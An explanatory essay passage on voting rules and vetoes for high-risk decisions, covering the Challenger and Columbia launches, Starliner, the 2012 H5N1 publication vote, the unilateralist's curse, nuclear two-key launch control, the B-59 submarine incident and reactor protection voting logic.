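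The two sides also had different delays in mind. In the first call, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was thinking of the precedent. A minimum of 53 °F might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April, and he objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. When General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, asked Mason why the launch could not wait a day, Mason said that a day would have brought no new information. "You would have gained temperature," Kutyna replied. The managers could have postponed one launch without deciding anything about the rest of the winter.

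The same reversal happened the next morning over ice. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, feared that ice from the launch tower might strike it. Rocco Petrone, who headed the company's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not think it was safe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them, Robert Glaysher, said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Three NASA engineering managers recommended going ahead. Aldrich did not take Glaysher's answer as an unqualified yes, but noted that Glaysher had not asked NASA to stop.

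The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, though it also criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that launching was dangerous. The ice did not cause the accident. If approval had required a yes from every contractor, Rockwell's "cannot assure" would have stopped the countdown. Under a veto rule, the statement had no effect, because Rockwell never said "no-go".

### Would a veto for the engineers have stopped the launch?

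There is a good case that polling the engineers as well, and requiring unanimity, would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and Thompson opposed it to the end, and when the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked for Thiokol's best seal experts in order, Lund named those two first. Hardy had said that he would not go against a Thiokol objection. Lucas testified that he would have objected had he known how many of the engineers were opposed, and the launch director said that NASA would not have launched below 53 °F had he known of the advice against it. The commission thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

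Some of this is hindsight, because the witnesses were speaking after seven people had died. Aldrich was more careful and said he would have reviewed the dispute in detail, but could not say what the decision would have been.

The engineers were also less united than the story usually suggests. Mason guessed that five or six of them doubted the launch at the end, and Lund guessed that about as many thought it acceptable. These guesses are weak evidence, because Mason had not asked the engineers to vote and Boisjoly denied that any of them had spoken in favour. However, Lund reported that Jack Kapp, the third expert on his list, later told him he would have made the same decision. Lund did not know the view of Jerry Burn, the fourth. If the engineers had shared one veto and decided by majority vote whether to use it, they might not have used it.

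Giving the head of engineering a veto would not have helped either, because Lund held that position and he changed his mind. McDonald had also helped the case for launching without meaning to. He mentioned during the call that the second ring was better placed to seal than the first, and Mason said Thiokol asked for the private discussion more because of this remark than because of NASA's criticism.

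If Boisjoly had held a veto, he would probably have stopped the launch. He believed that managers were entitled to the last word, which might have made him reluctant to use a veto against his employer. But he held that belief under rules that gave him no vote, and he had already opposed the managers openly in the caucus. Six months earlier, he had written to Lund that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". He had accepted further flights in normal conditions, but he thought this launch fell outside them.

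Such a veto would also stop many safe launches. If each of ten engineers could block a launch and each independently doubted a safe one 20% of the time, they would block 89% of safe launches. NASA could have limited the veto to critical parts operating outside the conditions in which they had flown, a narrow category that would still have covered the O-rings at 29 °F. The launch constraint of 1985 was a roughly similar block, and it failed because the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it. NASA would also have had to stop that manager from waiving the engineers' veto.

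### An authority outside the programme

The commission's recommendations included a policy on imposing and removing launch constraints, recordings of readiness reviews and management team meetings, and a place at the readiness review for the flight's commander or a representative. These measures made warnings more likely to reach senior managers, but they left the power to accept a risk with people who also had to meet a schedule.

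In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had played down the danger while the shuttle was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the attitudes and decisions of shuttle managers and engineers had been overconfident and often bureaucratic. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the ineffective "silent safety" system described by the Rogers Commission, in which budget cuts had left too few safety staff, with too little independence and authority.

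The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". A waiver like those Mulloy signed in 1985 would then need the consent of someone outside the shuttle programme. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted NASA to have a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again.

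An authority of this kind acts as a second voter who can veto departures from the rules. Like the outsider added to the committee of five, it works best if it has its own evidence. In its response to the board, NASA described a new Engineering and Safety Center that does independent testing and analysis as well as review. Independent tests of the cold O-rings would have given Thiokol's engineers the numbers that Mulloy and Hardy kept asking for.

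NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, with funding and reporting lines separate from those of the programmes. Under its management rules, a person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or register a formal dissent, which goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the agency's administrator. The dissenter gets no vote and cannot stop the flight. But under these rules a formal dissent by Boisjoly would have had to reach Aldrich, who learned of the dispute only after the accident.

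### Starliner

NASA faced a similarly structured choice in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster trouble on its first crewed flight. Two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, had gone to the International Space Station for a mission of eight to 14 days. According to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA*, NASA reviewed the flight data, ran tests on the ground and then decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed safely in September 2024. The astronauts came home in March 2025 in a capsule built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

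This time NASA did not wait for proof of danger. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in February 2026 investigators had still not found the root cause of the thruster failures, so nobody could have proved in 2024 that the thrusters would fail on the way home. Caution was also easier than it had been for Challenger's managers, because the astronauts were already somewhere safe and another vehicle could collect them. The capsule's safe landing does not show that NASA was wrong to keep them off it, because even a capsule with a one in ten chance of disaster would land safely nine times out of ten.

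A cautious decision can still result from a poor process. NASA released its investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes colleagues berating safety engineers on muted microphones and a climate in which managers ignored dissenting views. The investigators found technical and cultural failures that "collectively posed unacceptable risks to crew safety", according to Smithsonian Magazine. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reported that he would change the leadership.

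In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Michael Roberto (2026) recalled his research on Columbia, which examined why technical experts found it hard to voice dissent or share bad news. He saw many of the same problems in the Starliner mission, more than twenty years after the Columbia board called for an independent authority.

A "Type A" mishap is one that causes a death or more than $2 million in damage. Starliner's costs were more than a hundred times that figure, but NASA did not declare a mishap at first. Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation, according to Astronomy.

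## The bird flu papers of 2012: a majority vote on a release that could not be undone

NASA could keep Starliner's crew off the faulty capsule because another one could bring them home later. But once a journal publishes the details of a dangerous experiment, nobody can take them back from the people who have read them. In March 2012, a committee advising the US government voted on whether such details should be published.

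Two laboratories had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 is often deadly to people but does not spread easily among them. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both projects. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, whether the journals should publish the papers.

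### Two papers, two votes

In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish both papers with some details removed. Its members valued the main finding because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But they feared that people who wished to do harm would use the other details to repeat the experiments if they were published (NIH, 2012).

Publishing the papers without some details was a compromise between approving and rejecting them, but it required a secure way to pass those details to the health officials who needed them. None existed, and NIH officials came to believe that one could not be built quickly, if at all, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). By March, the board was in effect choosing between publishing the methods and suppressing them.

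The board also had new evidence when it met again on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier and Kawaoka had presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting in February, and both had then revised their papers. At the March meeting, board members questioned the two scientists, heard new findings about how the virus was evolving in the wild, and received a classified security briefing.

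According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), NSABB unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications. Collins (2012) gave the same figures in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*.

The twelve thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help anyone do harm in the near term. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals, and they worried that other countries would stop cooperating with the United States if it seemed to be withholding health information.

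The six drew the opposite conclusion about the virus from the same paper. They believed that Fouchier's altered strains spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the natural virus, so the paper would directly enable misuse. They approved Kawaoka's paper because his strains were less virulent. They also doubted the benefits of publishing Fouchier's, because H5N1 might evolve differently outside the laboratory and officials who concentrated on his mutations might miss the ones that mattered.

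The board's default was to support unrestricted communication. It made exceptions if others could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or if the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to stop publication, as it had on the shuttle's engineers, but the board had set this burden openly and in advance.

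### Who could overrule the twelve

The vote was advisory. NSABB (2012) said in a press statement that its recommendations would go to the director of NIH and the secretary of health and human services, who would then consult the rest of the government. The board's report sets no quota, so a 9 to 9 vote would have gone to the same officials, with no rule for interpreting it. On 19 April, Collins announced that he and the secretary agreed with the board and had told the journals so. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper two weeks later.

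Fouchier's paper also had to comply with Dutch law, and the Dutch government was doing its own review. He may not have intended to wait for it. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* links to an earlier story headed "Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study".

### What the board heard

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, voted for publishing Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. In a letter to NIH that leaked in April, he wrote that the agency had designed the meeting's agenda and choice of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred", but that he did not suspect a sinister motive. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. It appeared in CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre Osterholm directs.

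He made several specific complaints:

- The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect their own work.
- Nobody from frontline surveillance spoke, although the claim that publication would help surveillance was central to the case for it.
- The security briefing was one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, and it ignored the risk that careless scientists might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

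Osterholm also revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation, not in his paper, that let the virus spread without repeated passage from ferret to ferret. He wrote that the board had only "kicked the can down the road" and would soon face the same question about the next manuscript. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted no, called his points very valid.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, denied that the agenda favoured either side. She replied that NIH had sent members a draft on 21 March and could find no comment on it from Osterholm. She also wrote that the US agriculture department and the World Health Organization had sent surveillance experts, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough and helpful.

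We cannot tell from the two letters whether NIH slanted the meeting. But even with a fair agenda, every member hears the same speakers, so a speaker's mistake can mislead the whole board. A board that wants independent opinions could have some members consult experts of their own choosing before the vote. It could also bar anyone whose own research depends on the outcome from being its only source on a technical question.

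### Were twelve votes of eighteen enough?

The formula for the best quota, derived from Condorcet's work, gives how worried the board could have been about Fouchier's paper before voting and still have been right to publish it on a vote of 12 to 6. It assumes that all eighteen members were equally accurate, recognised danger as well as they recognised safety, made independent mistakes and voted sincerely. None of these assumptions is exactly true.

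The margin was six votes, so the votes have a strength of (*p*/(1 − *p*))⁶, and publishing is right if this is at least π*r*/(1 − π). The highest acceptable value of π, the chance of danger before the vote, is then:

| Members' accuracy | Strength of a 12 to 6 vote | Highest prior chance of danger, *r* = 1,000 | Highest prior chance of danger, *r* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | 1.1% | 0.001% |
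| 70% | 161 | 14% | 0.016% |
| 80% | 4,096 | 80% | 0.41% |

Suppose members are right 70% of the time, one such paper in ten is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous paper is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Twelve yes votes out of eighteen is then the right quota. To justify release, the votes must be at least 111 times as likely for a safe paper as for a dangerous one, and an 11–7 vote would have been only 30 times as likely.

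The loss ratio and the chance that a paper is dangerous, as estimated before the vote, must use the same definition of "dangerous". If a dangerous paper is one that would cause a pandemic, the loss ratio might be a million or more, but the chance is small. If it is one that a skilled attacker could use, the chance is higher, but the average loss is lower because most such papers would cause no outbreak. Members who take the loss ratio from one definition and the chance from the other will be either far too cautious or far too lax.

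Twelve votes are much weaker evidence when the members rely on the same information. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, eighteen members provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. A rough correction is to shrink the margin in the same proportion, which cuts the strength of the vote from 161 to about 3 for members who are right 70% of the time. At a loss ratio of 1,000, the board should then have recommended publication only if it had put the chance of danger below about 0.3% before the vote.

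The board also reviewed the papers twice, and each resubmission gives a sponsor another chance at a false approval. If a committee approves 5.8% of dangerous proposals, as a majority of five did in the earlier example, at least one of two independent reviews will approve 11% of them. New evidence can justify a second review, and there was some in this case. But rejecting the papers in March would have caused a delay, while a mistaken approval could not be corrected by another review because the details would already be public.

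### When anyone can release

The board expected Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, and others around the world, to attempt more such experiments. It could advise the US government about the papers it was reviewing, but a scientist with similar results could publish them without consulting the board. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any member of a group can act alone on everyone's behalf.

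In their model, *N* agents all want what is best for everyone. An initiative has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if it would do harm. No agent knows this value, so each forms an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, an agent correctly holds back from a harmful initiative with probability *F*(−*V*\*). The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

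$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

This chance rises with every additional agent. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish, reckless or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

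If six laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that all six hold back is 0.95⁶, or 74%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 26%. With twenty laboratories, it would be 64%.

One laboratory can do little about this by improving its own voting rule. If it adopted a unanimous committee that wrongly approves only 0.03% of dangerous papers, the chance of publication would fall from 26% to about 23%, because the other five laboratories would keep their existing rules. Competing AI developers are in the same position when they can release similar models.

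Shared errors weaken a unanimity rule, which relies on independent judgments to catch mistakes, but they make the curse milder. When one approval is enough, each independent judgment adds another chance of a wrong publication. If all six laboratories relied on the same analysis and always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrong publication would be 5%.

### One approval or all

Sah and Stiglitz use "polyarchy" for an organisation in which one approval is enough, and "hierarchy" for a chain in which every level must approve. The table applies their formula to the six laboratories, assuming each also has a 5% chance of wrongly holding back a safe paper.

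| Rule | Dangerous papers published | Safe papers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish (polyarchy) | 26% | 2 in 100 million |
| Four of six must agree | 0.009% | 0.2% |
| All six must agree (hierarchy) | 2 in 100 million | 26% |

The first and last rows show the curse in opposite directions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one agent can veto an initiative, as in the UN Security Council, the most pessimistic estimate decides and the group blocks too many good initiatives.

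In Sah and Stiglitz's framework, a polyarchy, which has a quota of one, suits a group that mostly sees good projects or whose members rarely accept bad ones. If half of such discoveries were dangerous, letting any one of the six laboratories publish would be best only if withholding a safe paper were about 130,000 times as bad as publishing a dangerous one, but for papers about pandemic viruses, publishing a dangerous one is the worse error.

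### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

Agents can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, but this is often impractical because they may not know who the others are. It can also be dangerous, because asking a dozen laboratories whether a discovery should stay secret means telling them about it, which is already a partial release.

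Agents can instead raise their own standard for acting without talking to anyone. An agent's decision to act changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against it, so a rational agent asks what the initiative is worth given that all the others think it harmful. This is the pivotal reasoning of the jury models, applied to a group with a quota of one. If initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, and the agents' errors are as large as the variation in true values, two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. For four agents facing an initiative worth −1, the higher standard cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that they miss an initiative worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%. Sah and Stiglitz had used a similar threshold in a 1986 paper, where each unit approves a project only if a noisy signal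 of its value exceeds a set level.

The remaining approach is to let somebody else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent act, removes the group's bias towards action, though the group is then no wiser than that one person. Bostrom and colleagues prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions or, where none exist, holding a majority vote among those able to act. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

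A simple majority suits their model, which is balanced in the same way as Sah and Stiglitz's, but a possible pandemic calls for a higher quota. Members can also allow for the loss ratio in their own estimates, but a committee should not count it twice by raising both its quota and each member's standard of proof.

The choice of voters can bias the result too. Scientists who thought an experiment too dangerous may never have learned how to do it, so a vote limited to those who can would leave them out. Osterholm's complaint about the expert speakers was similar, since the people best able to judge Fouchier's methods were the ones who had chosen to work on such viruses. Bostrom and colleagues consider widening the vote to everyone competent to judge, or everyone affected, but do not settle the question.

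### The case for acting alone

The main objection to the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to them presumably thought he should not, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses Bostrom and colleagues' admission to argue against the principle.

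Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest. As a counterexample, they cite Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for sport in 1859. The rabbits became the country's most hated pests. They add that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting people's tendency to defer too much. That tendency may be weaker in modern science, where researchers win prizes for being first.

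Ellsberg's case differs from Fouchier's because the people who would have voted on the Pentagon Papers worked for the government that the papers embarrassed, so their majority was a poor guide to the public interest. The harm from leaking a history of a war is also more limited than the harm from releasing a pandemic virus. Civilisation's survival of past leaks is weak evidence of how often a leak would be catastrophic. The objection is persuasive for whistleblowing about wrongdoing, but much less so for instructions that someone could use to kill large numbers of people.

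### American rules in late 2026

In 2012, the board noted that reviewers should identify dangerous work early, not when a paper is ready to print. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, puts the main decision at the funding stage. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes that could seriously harm society, including making a biological agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

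Research that might have such outcomes can still receive federal money, but only after a series of reviews:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal could fall under the policy.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five members, works with the scientist on a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
3. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement and passes the assessment on.
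4. A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
5. The agency decides.

This is close to Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, but the reviewers are less independent than in their model because every later reviewer reads an assessment that the applicant helped to write. An applicant who wrongly states that the policy does not apply may avoid the independent body unless the institution or the agency notices. The body may audit at most 25% of such statements each year, so even perfect audits would miss about three in four of the wrong ones.

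The policy sets no quorum, majority or unanimity requirement for the institutions' committees or for the independent body, and it does not fix the body's size. By contrast, the federal rules for research on human subjects specify both a quorum and a majority. The policy set a deadline of 18 October 2026 for creating the independent body, which is to write its own charter and procedures. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, which meets part of Osterholm's complaint. The body must publish its recommendations every year, but it need not publish vote counts or dissenters' reasons, which the NSABB published in 2012.

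The policy also does not explain whether an agency may overrule the body. It allows funding only after the body's "review and recommendation", but describes the recommendation as informing the agency's decision. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt defined criteria for deciding which research counts as dangerous. Such criteria could make reviewers more accurate, but a divided body would still need a quota.

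The default is clearer. An executive order has suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists, so missing the deadline delays research rather than letting it through.

The policy covers federally funded work and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences. It only encourages other American institutions to follow similar procedures, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Laboratories abroad without American funding answer to their own governments. A scientist with federal money needs several approvals in a row, but when several countries could make the same discovery, a single laboratory can release it.

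## Nuclear launch and reactor shutdown: systems in which one vote can stop or start

A scientist who makes a dangerous discovery can publish it without asking anyone. The designers of nuclear missile systems had to prevent such unilateral action, so they built controls that no single officer can operate. Reactor engineers worry about the opposite error, a reactor that keeps running when it should stop, so they let a few instruments shut it down automatically.

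### Two keys and two crews

Only the president can order the launch of a Minuteman, the long-range missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. The order goes as a coded message to officers who work in pairs in launch centres. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, both officers check that the message is genuine, each take a key from a safe, and turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet (3.7 metres) apart, so one person can't turn both.

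The two keys together produce what the Air Force calls a launch vote, as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, though the second vote can also come from an airborne command centre. The default is no launch. A crew that opposes a launch can try to inhibit it, but several other crews can override that crew, so it can delay the launch but not veto it.

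The Air Force limits the crew's power to prevent any launch without the president's order (nuclear surety) and to ensure a launch whenever the president gives the order (positive control).

A quota of two crews serves both aims. Suppose that five crews can vote on the same missiles, and that one officer in ten would refuse a genuine order or be unable to act on it. Both officers in a crew would then act, and so cast its vote, 81% of the time. A launch would fail 19% of the time if it depended on one crew, 65% if it needed all five, and about 0.6% if it needed any two of the five.

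If one officer in 1,000 would turn a key without an order, and officers acted independently, two or more of the five crews would do so about once in 100 billion opportunities. Officers who believe the same false message are not independent, so the true risk must be higher. The Air Force also screens its officers, and Wiese writes that this removes both those likely to launch without an order and those likely to refuse one.

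These officers check that a launch order is genuine. They do not judge whether it is wise or vote on whether to use nuclear weapons. The quota for that decision is one, the president. If the president makes a mistake, every crew receives the same valid code, so adding crews does not protect against it. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

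### Who had to agree aboard B-59

Witnesses' accounts only partly support the claim in popular histories that one officer's refusal aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 prevented a nuclear war.

On 1 October 1962, four diesel submarines left northern Russia for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships had found one of them, B-59, and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told the Soviet foreign ministry about this signal. The submarine commanders later said they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Peace News, however, reports that B-59 had received it. Some American sailors also dropped hand grenades because they resented having to use practice charges.

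Vadim Orlov, who led the signals intelligence team on board, gave the best-known account, published in English in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He remembered temperatures of 45 to 50 °C, almost deadly levels of carbon dioxide, and men fainting on duty. After about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not contact his superiors, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he shouted. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or a refusal.

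Other witnesses describe a crisis after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns. The National Security Archive (2022) compares several of these accounts, including one by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. Peace News summarises the historian Serhii Plokhy's account of what Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, remembered.

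| Witness | When Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov, on board | Under water, during the depth charges | He calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Ketov, on another submarine | On the surface, after the planes fired | A signalman blocked the ladder, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Leonenko, on board | Both under water and on the surface | On the surface, Arkhipov shouted down to stop the preparations |
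| Arkhipov, on board | He does not mention such an order | Savitsky saw that the planes were firing past the submarine |

In Ketov's version, the order never reached the torpedo officer, but in Leonenko's the crew had begun to prepare the torpedo. Of these four, only Arkhipov was on the conning tower with Savitsky, and he was reluctant to discuss what happened there. In his one known public account, a talk in 1997, he said only that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the gunfire had been an attack.

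It is also unclear whether Arkhipov had a veto. In the usual account, each captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board, though National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) calls the exact details controversial. According to The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, three officers had to agree on B-59 but only two on the other three submarines, and Arkhipov refused after the other two officers had agreed. Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes, said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

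Other evidence suggests that the captain could decide alone. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Arkhipov, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, quoted written instructions that let a commander use conventional weapons on orders from the head of the navy or if the submarine came under attack. He did not mention the consent of other officers.

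If true, the version in *The Past* would be the best argument for unanimity, because a majority of the three officers would have fired. But it goes further than Orlov's account, which does not report what Maslennikov thought. The more cautious reading is that Arkhipov talked the captain, Savitsky, out of a terrible mistake, whether or not he had a formal right to stop him. Savitsky had reason to listen, because Arkhipov was a respected colleague and chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade.

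In Ketov's version, Arkhipov also had better information, because he was still on the tower and could see the Americans signalling while Savitsky was trying to get below. A second voter is most useful when he can correct a mistake that the first cannot see. Under water, all three officers had endured the same heat and explosions and had no outside news, so they could easily have made the same mistake, and a unanimity rule would not have caught it.

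### How instruments vote

A reactor's protection system measures conditions inside the plant and shuts the reactor down, or scrams it, when a measurement passes a safe limit. Several sets of instruments, called channels, measure the same thing in case one of them fails.

Engineers describe the voting rule by how many devices must vote for a shutdown, or trip, and how many devices there are, as Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains. In a one-out-of-two system, written 1oo2, either device can trip the plant. In a two-out-of-three system, written 2oo3, two devices must agree.

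These numbers count votes to stop, whereas an approval quota counts votes to go ahead. A one-out-of-two system is therefore a unanimity rule for running the plant, since it runs only while both channels indicate that it is safe. Two-out-of-three is a majority rule whichever votes are counted.

Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and, in any month without one, a 1% chance of a false alarm. One-out-of-two misses an emergency only if both channels fail, with probability 0.01² = 0.01%. Two-out-of-three misses it if at least two channels fail:

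$$3\times 0.01^2\times 0.99+0.01^3=0.000298$$

or about 0.03%. By the same method:

| Votes needed to shut down | Real emergencies missed | False shutdowns per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

With two channels, designers can make one error very rare only by making the other about twice as common as it would be with one channel. A third channel lets them reduce both. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* describes the arrangement as three one-out-of-two systems for safety and three two-out-of-two systems for avoiding false shutdowns. Either error requires two channels to fail, and there are three possible pairs, so both figures are about three times 0.01%.

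Reactor protection systems usually use two-out-of-three or two-out-of-four logic, according to *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis*. A fourth channel lets technicians remove one for maintenance and still have three. The safety report for STP units 3 and 4, two reactors planned for Texas, combines two-out-of-four logic with a rule that any one condition on a long list is enough for a scram, or emergency shutdown. A second channel must therefore confirm the reading, but no second condition is needed.

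The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires protection systems to fail into a safe state. A channel that loses power should count as a vote to shut down, much as an abstention counts as a no on a committee that needs a majority of the members present.

### When every channel fails together

The figures in the table assume that channels fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's failures instead have a cause that affects every channel, such as a flood or a design flaw, the chance of a common failure is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%, and no voting rule can reduce it. Adding the independent failures brings the chance of missing an emergency to 0.11% for one-out-of-two, 0.12% for two-out-of-three and 0.10% for two-out-of-four. Adding a second channel under one-out-of-two therefore reduces missed emergencies by a factor of about nine, compared with 100 if all failures were independent. The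 same arithmetic applies to committee members who all read one faulty report.

Software has made it harder to rule out a failure that affects several channels at once. In older, analogue protection systems, engineers could usually assume that such a failure would develop slowly, through corrosion or wear. An NRC report on computer-based systems warns that this assumption no longer holds, because identical channels can run the same faulty program.

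The remedy is a backup that works differently from the main system. NRC criteria call for diversity in design and operating principles as far as practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that plants often add a separate "diverse actuation system" in case the main protection system fails. Even a backup that fails one time in ten would cut missed emergencies under two-out-of-three voting from 0.12% to about 0.012%, provided it shares no weakness with the main system. A fourth identical channel would reduce them far less.

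Failures sometimes spread beyond one part of a plant. Koshy, of the NRC, describes an electrical fault that left two sets of safety equipment without power for 22 minutes. An unrelated fault stopped the backup gas turbines from starting. A flaw in the control logic also kept relief valves open when two power supplies failed, which reduced the cooling that the working equipment could provide.

### Which act is the dangerous one?

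Missile crews and reactor instruments both work on the principle that a dangerous act should require many votes and a safe one few. NASA's last polls before the Challenger launch came closer to the reverse, since the countdown continued unless somebody objected.

A committee can also apply this principle after it has approved something. Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to approve a product and four to withdraw it. Two doubters can block the approval, but they can't reverse it later. If evidence of danger then appears and each member recognises it 80% of the time, the committee fails to withdraw the product 26% of the time. If any one member can withdraw it, the committee fails 0.03% of the time.

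Stopping equipment is not always safe. A reactor core is safer when shut down, but its cooling pumps must keep running. Tyrväinen (2022) modelled a plant in which the protection system sent spurious "off" signals when it detected failures. Those signals alone could disable a safety function, whereas undetected failures only passed control to the backup. Designers therefore have to decide for each piece of equipment whether "off" is safe.

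A country that relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation also regards a failure to launch as dangerous, so the Air Force does not give each crew a permanent veto.

### How false alarms wear a veto down

With the same channels as before and a real emergency in one month out of 1,000, a one-out-of-two system causes about 20 false shutdowns for every real emergency. A two-out-of-three system causes about 0.3, so roughly three in four of its shutdowns are justified. The extra false shutdowns of the one-out-of-two system are worth accepting only if a missed emergency is about 99,000 times as bad as a false shutdown. A meltdown might be that bad, but the comparison assumes that nobody interferes with the system.

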